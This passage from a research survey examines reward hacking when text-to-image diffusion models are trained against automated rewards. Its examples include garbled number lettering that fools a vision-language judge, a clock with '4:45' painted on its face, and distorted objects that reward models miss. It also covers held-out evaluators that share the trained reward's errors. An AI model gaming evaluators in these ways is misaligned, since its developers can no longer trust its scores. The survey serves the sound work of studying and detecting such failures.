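A separate check of how well the pictures matched their prompts did not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues scored the pictures with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates prompt match, coherence and style from 1 to 5. Over training, the style rating fell from 3.24 to 3.09, but the prompt-match rating rose from 3.30 to 3.45. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts describe only objects and their attributes, so losing other detail does not worsen the match. That is mostly right, but the prompts also specify a photo. If UnifiedReward lowered the match rating because the pictures were flat drawings, the gain from correct objects was larger.

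### A number written instead of counted

Vision-language models can check pictures against prompts that do not fit a detector's fixed list of objects and colours, but the reward then depends on the picture only through what the model writes about it. Black and colleagues encountered this problem when they used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts of the form "n animals", such as "six turtles". As in the dolphins-on-bikes example, LLaVA answered a question such as "what is happening in this image?", and the reward used BERTScore to measure how much of the prompt's meaning the answer contained.

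BERTScore turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of length one that reflects its meaning in context. In the version that Black and colleagues used, called recall, it looks for the closest match in the description $d$ to each word in the prompt $c$, and averages the similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i \in c} \max_{j \in d} \; u_i \cdot v_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of a prompt word, $v_j$ that of a description word, and $|c|$ the number of words in the prompt. If LLaVA's description is "a group of turtles on a beach", the prompt word "turtles" has a perfect or near-perfect match and "six" has a poor one. The extra words about the beach barely lower the score.

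The score rises when something in the picture makes LLaVA write "six", and no step in the procedure has to count the turtles. Drawing six turtles is one way to get that answer, but during training the generator began to add lettering that loosely resembled the requested number. One published picture has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is poor at writing, but LLaVA evidently still recognized the number in the garbled words. This probably also explains how training could arrive at the trick gradually. Any picture with smudges enough like letters to make "six" slightly more likely would have scored above average, and the next round would have contained more such smudges. Black and colleagues give the turtles as an example but do not report how often the lettering appeared, so it is unclear how much of the rise in reward came from writing and how much from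 better counting.

They call this a typographic attack, which *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) defines as a misclassification caused by text that an attacker adds to an image. For example, a classifier might label a photo of a cat as a dog because someone has written "dog" across it. Normally a person chooses the words to fool the model, but in the turtle case ordinary reward training produced the attack without any instruction to write.

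Attacks that exploit this weakness also transfer between models. Wang, Zhao and Larson used CLIP to choose which words to add to which images, and the attacks then worked on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. The same lettering may therefore cause errors in both models when a developer uses one such model to check another.

The exploit also occurs with a newer vision-language model and without reinforcement learning. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) left the generator's weights unchanged and searched for high-scoring images during generation. For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", it asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL whether the clock was showing 4:45. The search returned a clock whose hands showed the wrong time but which had "4:45" written on its face, and Qwen2.5-VL gave it a high score.

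Sabour and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. One was to write a longer question that explicitly ruled out such tricks. This worked when the question listed a few exceptions, but with four or more the search got stuck on mediocre images. The other was to replace the question with three simpler ones, each about the position of one hand, and add up the answers. For the minute hand, the question was whether it pointed at 9.

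Splitting the question was more reliable in practice, probably because "4:45" written on the clock face doesn't show where the minute hand is. But it requires running the vision-language model several times per image, and someone has to work out in advance what a correct picture looks like, which is easier for a clock than for most prompts.

Another option is to penalize the lettering itself. *WeLM-Image* (2026), which describes a Tencent image generator, labels each training prompt by whether text could reasonably appear in the picture. If it could not, any visible text lowers the reward. If text is optional, only wrong, malformed or illegible text lowers it. Either rule should penalize "sixx ttutttas" if the checker notices the letters. The developers found open-source vision-language models weak at spotting malformed characters, especially Chinese ones, and trained a separate model to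 do this.

### Extra objects under a checklist

Ban and colleagues' faithfulness reward also splits one judgment into simpler questions, but does so automatically for every prompt. A language model turned their 10,000 training prompts into 182,230 yes/no questions about the requested objects, attributes, relations and styles. The questions form a tree, so if the answer to "Is there a horse?" is no, "Is the horse brown?" also counts as no. The reward is the share of questions that a vision-language model answers yes.

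The instructions for writing the questions ruled out questions about anything the prompt neither mentions nor implies. This keeps the checklist fair, but it also means that an unrequested object normally doesn't lower the score. It can even raise the score if it makes a requested object easier to recognize.

Ban and colleagues found an example in a model they trained on both the faithfulness reward and a preference reward. The prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea, but the model also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. They attribute this to extra objects making the requested concepts easier to recognize. A solid horse is easier for a judge to identify as a toy than a shape in steam.

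The tree may strengthen this incentive. Suppose one of 18 questions asks whether the toys are present, and three others depend on it. If the judge fails to recognize the toys, the picture loses all four points, or 22% of the reward. Drawing solid toys secures the first point and gives the model a chance at the other three, although the correct answer to "Are the toys made of steam?" might still be no.

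This failure is the opposite of the one under GenEval, where things disappeared from the scene. The checklist may not have caused it alone, because preference rewards also encourage decoration. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on the faithfulness reward alone, the pictures looked washed out and lost scenery and styles that the prompts had requested. This loss looks more like the GenEval result than like the toy horse. The pictures won only 37% of comparisons with the original model's, with either Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.4 as judge.

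Perhaps the clutter appears only when both rewards are used, because the checklist favors objects that are easy to recognize and the preference reward favors a fuller scene. Counting the unrequested objects in pictures from the preference-only, faithfulness-only and combined runs would help settle this.

### When the measurement is exact

Many of these exploits depend on a checker's mistakes, such as misreading slanted text or accepting a caption in place of the right number of objects. But Black and colleagues' experiments with file size show that a perfect checker would not solve the problem.

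"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" used DDPO to fine-tune a model on prompts for 398 kinds of animal, with JPEG file size as the reward. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended on the image's content. JPEG needs little data for smooth areas and a lot for fine, irregular detail. When the reward favored small files, DDPO removed the backgrounds and smoothed the animals. When it favored large files, DDPO added sharp edges and fine noise, and with enough training the animals disappeared and only noise remained.

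The file-size score had no errors to exploit, because the noisy files really were larger. Noise would be a success for someone who wanted only large files. It counts as reward hacking only because the prompt also asked for an animal, and the reward did not depend on whether the image showed one. The text reward likewise does not depend on the rest of the prompt. A text reader that could handle any slant would remove one reason to enlarge the letters, but an otherwise blank wall with "diamond sale" on it would still score 1.0.

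## The distortions that common rewards overlook

The exploits described so far come from different generators, trained on different prompts with different algorithms, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to each. Hong and colleagues trained one generator, Janus-Pro, on one set of prompts and varied the reward. Each kind of reward had its own bias, but malformed objects and bodies appeared under all of them.

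### One generator, four settings

The prompts came from Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, who had used 6,786 of them to train Janus-Pro themselves. Many describe a few objects with particular colours, materials or positions. Hong and colleagues went through the set three times, or about 3,000 training steps, in each of four settings:

- HPSv2, the preference reward that made Clark and colleagues' pictures more colourful.
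- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever objects a text names.
- ORM (for "output reward model"), a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer yes if a picture matches the whole prompt and no if it doesn't. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked eight measures during training. Three were the training rewards, and the others were the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore, UnifiedReward, DeQA and VQAScore. DeQA rates image quality, and VQAScore uses a vision-language model to measure how well a picture matches its prompt.

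Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores and lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Training on either content reward did roughly the reverse, steadily raising the reward itself while lowering HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend in any setting. In the HPSv2 run, the measures began to collapse early, soon after step 1,200, and the published curves stop there.

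The aesthetic score rose when HPSv2 was the reward, but this is weak evidence of better pictures because the LAION predictor behind that score favors artwork. PickScore is more informative, because pictures that people liked more should have raised it along with HPSv2. However, each published curve covers only one category of prompts (for example, prompts about position for the Grounding DINO score), so the curves show only a selection of the results.

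The pictures differed as the earlier experiments would suggest. HPSv2 led to vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, often so saturated that the scene no longer looked real, and adding Grounding DINO did not fix this. Grounding DINO or ORM alone led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which Hong and colleagues describe as flatter and less varied. Wang and colleagues saw much the same when they trained FLUX.1-dev on GenEval, so plain scenes are not limited to one generator or detector.

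Hong and colleagues did not ask people to rate the trained models' pictures, but Jiang and colleagues did for some similar rewards. Eight graduate students ranked pictures from four trained versions of Janus-Pro by looks alone, with three points for first place and none for last. One version had trained only on a question-answering reward, which turns each object in the prompt into a short question such as "a red dog?". It averaged 0.22 points, so it must have come last in more than three-quarters of the rankings. Yet of the seven reward combinations that Jiang and colleagues tried, this one gave the highest automatic score on complex prompts.

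### Warped rackets and merged bodies

The failure common to all four settings was distorted structure. For the prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", the trained models drew rackets with physically implausible shapes. When the prompt asked for a person to the right of a bear, one image merged a human body with a bear's head. Other images had duplicated limbs or objects with overlapping outlines.

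To test whether the rewards could have discouraged this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but human annotators had judged one clean and the other distorted. A reward got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Distorted image higher | Tie |
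|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPSv2 | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| LAION aesthetic | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

HPSv2 did about as well as chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA, another network that rates image quality, did worse than chance by a margin unlikely to be luck. ImageReward was the best of the eight, but it scored the distorted image higher in 62 pairs.

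Two images of the same prompt differ in much more than the distortion. The distorted images may also have tended to be more colourful or dramatic, and the LAION predictor could have scored them higher for that reason. The test therefore shows that a distortion has little effect on the score compared with the ordinary differences between two pictures, not that it has no effect. Editing a third arm into a clean picture and scoring it again would measure the effect directly. The ordinary differences still matter for training, though, because the algorithm also compares separate pictures of the same prompt.

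The two content rewards, Grounding DINO and ORM, failed in a different way, usually giving both images the same score. When the scores differed, Grounding DINO scored the clean image higher in 46 of 59 cases, and ORM did so in 39 of 53.

### Why a tie corrects nothing

A detector-based reward often gives different images the same score because it has few possible values. In Jiang and colleagues' version, a prompt about position earns up to 0.4 for the presence of the objects and up to 0.6 for their arrangement. An image in which the detector finds a cup above a racket, with the two well apart, earns the full 1.0 even if the racket's frame is bent.

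Jiang and colleagues generated eight images per prompt and used group-relative advantages. If all eight images receive a reward of 1.0 but five show warped rackets, every advantage is zero because every reward equals the group mean. Training on that prompt then does nothing to make the model more likely to generate undistorted rackets like those in the other three images.

A tie can do more harm when it covers only part of the group. Suppose two of the eight pictures have the cup below the racket and earn 0.4. The mean is then 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the advantage is −1.73 for each of these two and +0.58 for each of the other six. Training makes all six more probable and gives pictures with warped rackets the same weight as those with sound ones.

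A second reward breaks the tie, but it may favour the distorted image. In one of the published pairs, for "a wooden table and a fabric hat", both images score 1.0 with Grounding DINO, while HPSv2 gives 0.2878 to the clean image and 0.2893 to the distorted one. If these two images were the whole group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn that difference of 0.0015 into advantages of −1 for the clean image and +1 for the distorted one. The same arithmetic may help explain why the combined reward still led to saturated pictures, since once most images contain the right objects in the right places, their HPSv2 scores determine which ones get positive advantages.

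### Whether training adds distortions

Hong and colleagues call the distortions a deeper form of reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by bypassing correct structure, but their measurements support a weaker claim. They scored the models on EvalAlign, a benchmark whose faithfulness rating measures how well a picture's content matches reality.

| Training reward | Faithfulness, 1B | Faithfulness, 7B |
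|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPSv2 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.756 | 0.861 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.784 | 0.896 |

1B and 7B are the smaller and larger versions of Janus-Pro. HPSv2 and ORM lowered the rating slightly, and Grounding DINO raised it slightly. The rating can change by more than this, since it rose much further when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a reward they designed to penalize distortions. The two 7B runs with Grounding DINO have identical ratings to four decimal places, which may be a copying error.

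The evidence from a stronger generator is similar. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with ordinary Flow-GRPO. The share of pictures without anomalies rose from 42.2% to 44.5% according to HumanRefiner, a separate model that looks for malformed people, and from 62.2% to 69.5% according to Li and colleagues' own defect detector. Neither figure suggests that training introduced new defects. But the pictures got worse in other respects. Experts preferred the trained model's picture in only 42.1% of blind comparisons with the original, and the Fréchet inception distance rose from 18.4 to 24.5. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so these results may not show Flow-GRPO at its best.

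On average, then, training on the common rewards seems to leave distortions about as bad as before. This counts as reward hacking only if structure gets worse as the score rises, and so far the fall in the other measures is clearer evidence of hacking. But the ratings come from models, and an average could hide new distortions that replaced old ones. A blind human count of malformed bodies and objects, on the same prompts before and after training, would be better evidence.

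A whole-image score can easily miss small defects. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the median box around a defect covers about 1,224 pixels, or roughly 35 by 35. If a scorer shrinks an image from 1,024 pixels across to 224, a common input size for CLIP, such a defect ends up less than eight pixels wide. Janus-Pro generates images of only 384 by 384 pixels, which leaves few pixels for a hand even before any shrinking. Neither limit would explain a failure to penalize a defect as large as a bear's head on a person.

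### Realism in a weaker and a stronger model

Another benchmark, WISE (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), complicates the account. Its 1,000 prompts usually hint at their subject without naming it, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" for mooncakes. The vision-language model GPT-4o rates each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues report the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

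| Model | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B | HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B | Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| 1B | ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| 1B | HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| 7B | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B | HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B | Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
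| 7B | ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| 7B | HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Every reward improved all three ratings for the 1B model. HPSv2 raised judged realism from 0.355 to 0.452, even though Hong and colleagues describe the HPSv2 pictures as unrealistic. For the 7B model, HPSv2 lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency slightly. Grounding DINO also reduced the 7B model's realism, while ORM and the combined reward increased it.

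The most likely explanation is that the smaller model had more room to improve. After HPSv2 training, the two models had almost the same realism scores, 0.452 and 0.475, although they had started nearly 0.2 apart. Perhaps HPSv2 pushes any generator toward a vivid style that GPT-4o rates a little below 0.5 for realism. This would raise the score of a model that starts at 0.355 and lower the score of one that starts at 0.547. The two models' scores did not converge under the other rewards, and two models are too few to establish a rule.

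A second benchmark, LMM4LMM, shows the same split with different judges. Training against HPSv2 raised the 1B model's rating for perceived quality from 0.406 to 0.424 and lowered the 7B model's from 0.439 to 0.436. The 7B model's drop is tiny, but its match with the prompt also fell, from 0.542 to 0.521. The 7B run with HPSv2 was the only one of the eight runs to end with a lower total score than the untrained model.

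The length of training could also have contributed. Hong and colleagues do not state which checkpoint of the HPSv2 runs they evaluated. Training on this reward leads to collapse soon after step 1,200, so a difference of a few hundred steps could matter. The 7B baseline's overall WISE score is also unusually high, at 0.47 in their table against 0.35 in Niu and colleagues', while the 1B scores nearly agree (0.28 and 0.26). The larger model may have first generated a description of the scene, as in Jiang and colleagues' method. Niu and colleagues found that plainer wording of the prompts doubled the 7B model's score.

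A higher realism rating also doesn't prove that there were fewer distortions. The rubric combines photographic quality and physical plausibility in one score, so better lighting can offset a malformed hand. GPT-4o may also miss the hand. GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, had a recall of only 0.41 on Li and colleagues' benchmark of structural defects. The precision reported with it implies more false alarms than the benchmark has clean images, so the figures cannot be a simple count of images and are only a rough guide. The 1B model's pictures could therefore have become more realistic overall while still having extra limbs.

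Both versions of Janus-Pro are weak by current standards. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports overall WISE scores of 0.80 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.89 for the best system it tested, under the same GPT-4o protocol. If a preference reward reduces the realism of even a model that scores 0.47, a much better model probably has more realism to lose. Ban and colleagues' results suggest the same, since preference-only training did far more damage to Ideogram-4 than to the weaker FLUX.2-dev.

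## How reward hacking is detected and measured

The training score rises during both reward hacking and real improvement, so developers need a second measure of the same pictures to tell the two apart. Every measure in use has its own faults. In one careful comparison, a trained model was well ahead of a simple alternative when measured with a detector, tied with it when measured with a vision-language model, and somewhere in between when judged by people.

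### Plotting one score against another

The usual check is to train on one reward model and score the images with another, called the held-out evaluator. In an early example, Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and also measured the LAION aesthetic score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They reported a drop for only this one of their four prompts, so an average over all four could have hidden it. The LAION score also ignores the prompt, so it could not show whether the images still had four wolves.

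*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the check for reward hacking into a standard plot of a held-out score against the training reward. If the curve turns downward, further gains on the training reward are reducing something that the held-out score measures.

Plotting against the reward instead of training time compares methods more fairly, because a slow method can look safe just because it has optimized less. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 2 weight updates per round and with 100. Using 100 updates raised the reward faster, but the plot also showed more overoptimization. They likewise compared sample images when every trained model had an aesthetic score of about 7.

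Zhang and colleagues used three pairs of rewards with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Models trained on the aesthetic score were tested on ImageReward, those trained on HPSv2 on PickScore, and those trained on PickScore on HPSv2. In all three cases, DDPO and AlignProp, a reward-backpropagation method, did worse on the held-out score than their own method, TDPO-R, which a later section covers.

Zhang and colleagues count both a decline and a slow rise in the held-out score as signs of overoptimization. A decline is much better evidence, because a slow rise may mean only that the training reward and the held-out score measure somewhat different things. If the two have a correlation of 0.7 across ordinary pictures, choosing pictures that are one standard deviation better on the training reward would typically raise the held-out score by only 0.7 standard deviations, even without any overoptimization.

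### Evaluators with the same errors

A held-out evaluator can detect an exploit only if it does not reward the same exploit. One way to see this is to split each score into the true quality $q$, an error $e$ that both scores share, and an error of its own:

$$s_{\text{train}} = q + e + u, \qquad s_{\text{held-out}} = q + e + w$$

If training lowers quality by 0.2 and raises the shared error by 0.5, both scores rise by 0.3 and the plot looks like an improvement. The held-out score can also give a false alarm, since it drops if $w$ falls while quality stays the same. This could happen with the LAION predictor if the pictures merely became less like paintings.

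Two of Zhang and colleagues' three tests pair HPSv2 with PickScore. These models probably make many of the same errors because both started from the same CLIP network. Comparing their scores can still reveal some overfitting, as it did in Clark and colleagues' runs.

The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward have less in common, since ImageReward builds on BLIP instead of CLIP and takes the prompt into account. But both learned from human judgments, and if the people who made those judgments tended to overlook malformed hands, neither score would penalize them much. Hong and colleagues' test on distorted images suggests this risk is real, because even ImageReward often gave the distorted image the higher score.

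### Realism, variety and human judgment

Other measures do not depend on a reward model at all. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated vectors ($g$) with those of the reference vectors ($r$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

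FID can detect changes that a score for single images misses, because a shift in style moves the mean of the image features and a loss of variety shrinks their covariance. However, FID does not use the prompts, so it would stay the same if the images generated for cat prompts were swapped with those generated for dog prompts.

FID also depends on the choice of reference set. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) used the reference images of MJHQ-30K, which come from the image generator Midjourney. A low FID on that set means that pictures resemble Midjourney's, which is not the same as looking real. People may not want realism anyway, as the guidance-scale choices in Kirstain and colleagues' app suggested.

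Diversity scores measure the loss of variety directly. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, generated 32 images per prompt and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between every two images, divides the table by the number of images, and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

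Diversity among 32 images can be scored from 1, when they are all identical, to 32, when they have nothing in common. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 4.86 at its default guidance scale of 4.5. After Flow-GRPO training on the GenEval reward, it scored 3.08. Raising the original model's guidance scale to 7 also lowered its score, to 4.28, so a fair comparison has to keep the guidance scale the same.

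A high diversity score can also come from mistakes, because a model that gets the prompt wrong in different ways produces varied pictures. Bhatnagar therefore repeated the comparison on correct images alone, using the 202 prompts where both models had at least eight. Eight correct images from the original model (at guidance 7) counted as 2.61 different images, while eight from the trained model counted as 2.19. So training removed some variety that users might have wanted.

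Unlike FID or diversity scores, vision-language judges can check whether a picture matches its prompt, and they are cheap enough to use on thousands of images. However, they tend to accept errors that similar models also overlook. Human judgment is the closest thing to ground truth, but the results depend on what people are asked. People choosing the better of two attractive pictures may not notice a missing object. Bhatnagar's labellers instead saw a list of statements, such as "the laptop is green" and "the laptop is left of the pizza", and an image counted as correct only if every statement was true.

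Even with such a list, two labellers gave different verdicts on 46 of 407 images in one set, mostly because they judged colours differently. They disagreed, for example, about whether a cut watermelon counted as pink. Written rules later settled most of these cases. In a separate set of 100 images, two labellers agreed on 98.

### One trained image against the best of sixteen

Bhatnagar asked how many pictures from the original model it takes to match one from the trained model. Answering this required reliable judgments of both models' pictures, so the study also tested the judges.

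Bhatnagar tested the original and trained models on 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval. 258 of the prompts combined objects that the training reward's detector could recognize, and 140 used everyday objects outside the detector's list. The original model made 16 images for each prompt, and Bhatnagar kept the one that a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, rated most likely to show what the prompt described. The trained model made one image for each prompt.

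Two automatic judges checked whether each image was correct. The first combined the OWLv2 detector with GenEval's rules and the same CLIP colour classifier that the training reward used. The second was a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each prompt. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the main test in a written plan that counted an image as correct only if both judges passed it.

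By this standard, a single image from the original model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, the best of 16 for 58.8%, and a single image from the trained model for 68.0%. The trained model led the best of 16 by 9.3 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 12.8. The lead was almost the same when images were scored with the detector alone. With the vision-language judge alone, the best of 16 led by 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

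Because the judges disagreed, Bhatnagar had people check one best-of-16 image and one trained-model image for every prompt. They put the trained model 5.5 points ahead. In a second check, planned before its images were drawn, the lead was 6.5 points. The table compares the judges on the images from the first check.

| Judge | Best of 16 | Trained model | Trained model's lead | Correct images passed (best of 16 / trained) | Wrong images passed (best of 16 / trained) |
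|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 | – | – |
| Both judges | 58.0% | 68.1% | 10.1 | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The size of the lead is uncertain. The first human check gave an interval of 0.8 to 10.3 points, but Bhatnagar decided on that check only after seeing the main result. The second check, with an interval of 2.0 to 11.1 points, is stronger evidence, although it used the same prompts and drew from the same stored images. An earlier comparison found a lead of 1.3 points, with an interval of −6.3 to 8.8, but it used only 80 prompts, and a human study that small could easily have missed the difference.

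### Why the two judges disagreed

The last two columns of the table explain the disagreement. If people find a share $h$ of the images correct, and a judge passes a share $a$ of the correct images and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the judge's overall pass rate is

$$a h + b(1 - h)$$

For the detector, this gives $0.789 \times 0.704 + 0.136 \times 0.296 \approx 0.60$ for the best of 16 and $0.897 \times 0.759 + 0.094 \times 0.241 \approx 0.70$ for the trained model. Most of the exaggeration comes from $a$, because the detector rejected about one in five of the original model's correct images but only one in ten of the trained model's.

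Most of these extra rejections occurred on prompts that mention colours. On those prompts, the detector passed 82% of the trained model's correct images but only 61% of the correct best-of-16 images. The colour classifier is a plausible cause, since the training reward uses the same one. Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a classifier trained elsewhere. The difference between the two pass rates on colour prompts then shrank from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. The shared classifier explains at most part of the bias.

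This kind of check names the colour of each detected object, and Bhatnagar suggests that training may have taught the model to use colours that the check identifies easily. This would resemble the large, level lettering that Wang and colleagues found when a model was trained with a text reward. Object size does not explain the detector's bias, because the trained model drew smaller objects.

The training reward exaggerated the lead even more than the detector judge did. On the 258 prompts with objects that it could recognize, people put the trained model 5.8 points ahead in the first check, while its lead measured by the reward was 16.7 points.

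The vision-language judge passed the same share of correct images from both sources, but it passed 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 18.8% of the wrong trained-model images. If it had passed wrong images from both sources at the lower rate, the trained model would have scored about four points higher than best-of-16. The gap probably arose because each best-of-16 image was chosen for scoring higher with a vision-language model than 15 others, so any remaining errors tended to be ones such models miss. Although picking the top score out of 16 is a weak form of optimization, the images that exploited the judge in this comparison came from the untrained model.

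Two other vision-language judges had the same problem. Idefics3-8B, from a different model family, and a version of the original judge with four times as many parameters each passed roughly a third of the wrong best-of-16 images. A larger judge, or one from another company, is therefore not necessarily independent enough.

### Gains that were real

The trained model's higher score did reflect a real improvement. In a third human check, which used a single image per prompt from each model, people judged the original model's image correct for 58.0% of the prompts and the trained model's image correct for 79.1%. That gain of 21 points is smaller than the 27 points measured by the automatic judges.

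The breakdown by prompt type shows where the automatic verdicts could be trusted. It gives the trained model's lead over the best of 16, in points. The human figures come from the first check.

| Prompt type | Prompts | Lead, both judges | Lead, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | 60 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| Position, new objects | 19 | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| Three coloured objects | 60 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
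| Two coloured objects, new objects | 21 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| Two kinds of object to count | 60 | −19.3 | −18.3 |

People confirmed the lead almost exactly for positions, but most of it disappeared for colours without a position. The groups are small and Bhatnagar did not plan this split, though the second human check gave similar figures for every type.

In another part of the study, a labeller looked through up to eight of the original model's images for each prompt to find a correct one. On the 79 prompts that ask for a position, the labeller found one for 52%, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Seeing the original model's images in a row may have made labellers more generous to it, in which case the true difference is larger. On the other 319 prompts, three images from the original model were enough to match the success rate of one from the trained model.

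The same reward led to a large, real improvement in layout, but the improvement in colour was much smaller than the judges measured. A rising score is not by itself evidence of hacking, even when the reward is a simple detector. There was also no clear sign that the pictures looked worse. The trained model's images averaged 5.44 on the LAION aesthetic score, compared with 5.45 for the original's, and PickScore rose slightly. But both scores have known biases, and the labellers checked only whether the content was correct. People would need to vote on image quality to rule out the flat, empty scenes that Wang and colleagues saw when they trained FLUX.1-dev on the same kind of reward.

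### The best checkpoint and the rest of the run

Training saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, but a paper usually reports only one. If that is the best one, readers cannot tell whether the model got worse with further training. Suppose one method's win rates against the original model at five successive checkpoints are 0.52, 0.58, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.31, while another's are 0.52, 0.56, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.57. In a table of best checkpoints, the first method would seem slightly better, at 0.58 to 0.57, even though continued training makes its model worse than the original.

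Several of the results described so far involve choosing a checkpoint. Black and colleagues reported that they picked by eye the last one before deterioration. Jia and colleagues trained fast generators on ImageReward and chose each method's checkpoint by its FID, which is a sensible guard against picking a badly hacked model. But they then compared the methods by ImageReward score, which rose from 0.781 to 0.998 with their own method. They measured these scores on prompts from a different collection, which tests whether the gain carries over to new prompts but not whether it would hold up under a different evaluator.

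Choosing the best of several noisy measurements also inflates the result. Ban and colleagues' best-of-five win rate of 0.507 has a standard error of about 0.013, based on its interval. If all five checkpoints were exactly as good as the original model and their errors were independent, the highest win rate would average about 0.516, which is above the reported figure. The true bias is probably smaller, because every checkpoint was tested on the same prompts and the errors are therefore not fully independent.

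Reporting a single checkpoint is reasonable if the question is what a developer could release, since the developer can stop training early (the next section discusses how well this works). The checkpoint should then be chosen on one set of prompts and evaluated on another. Determining whether a method prevents hacking requires held-out scores for the whole run, including the part after the peak.

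## Unlimited reward maximization and penalties for leaving the original model

Choosing the best checkpoint limits the damage from reward hacking but does not explain why further training does harm. Clark and colleagues, who developed DRaFT, attributed the problem to the rewards themselves. They wrote that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards" and that finding these deficiencies is a step toward fixing them. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) quote this passage in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and disagree. They argue that maximizing the average reward without restriction makes hacking unavoidable, whatever the reward measures.

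Developers mainly need better reward models if Clark and colleagues' explanation is right, but if Jena and colleagues are right, developers would need to limit how far training can go even with a much better reward model.

### Why the average reward favors a single picture

Suppose that for one prompt, the generator can produce image A, with a reward of 0.9, or image B, with a reward of 0.8. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the average reward by 0.001, and no other term in the objective offsets this gain. The same is true of each further point until B never appears. Repeating this for every pair of images leaves only the image with the highest reward.

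Jena and colleagues prove this with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, which enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one:

$$\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx - \mu\left(\int p(x)\,dx - 1\right) = \int p(x)\,\big[r(x)-\mu\big]\,dx + \mu$$

Wherever $r(x)$ is above $\mu$, increasing $p(x)$ always raises the objective, so $p(x)$ would grow without limit. The multiplier $\mu$ must therefore be at least the highest reward. Wherever $r(x)$ is below $\mu$, the best value of $p(x)$ is zero. If $\mu$ were above every reward, all probabilities would be zero and could not sum to one. So $\mu$ equals the highest reward, and all the probability is on the image that has that reward.

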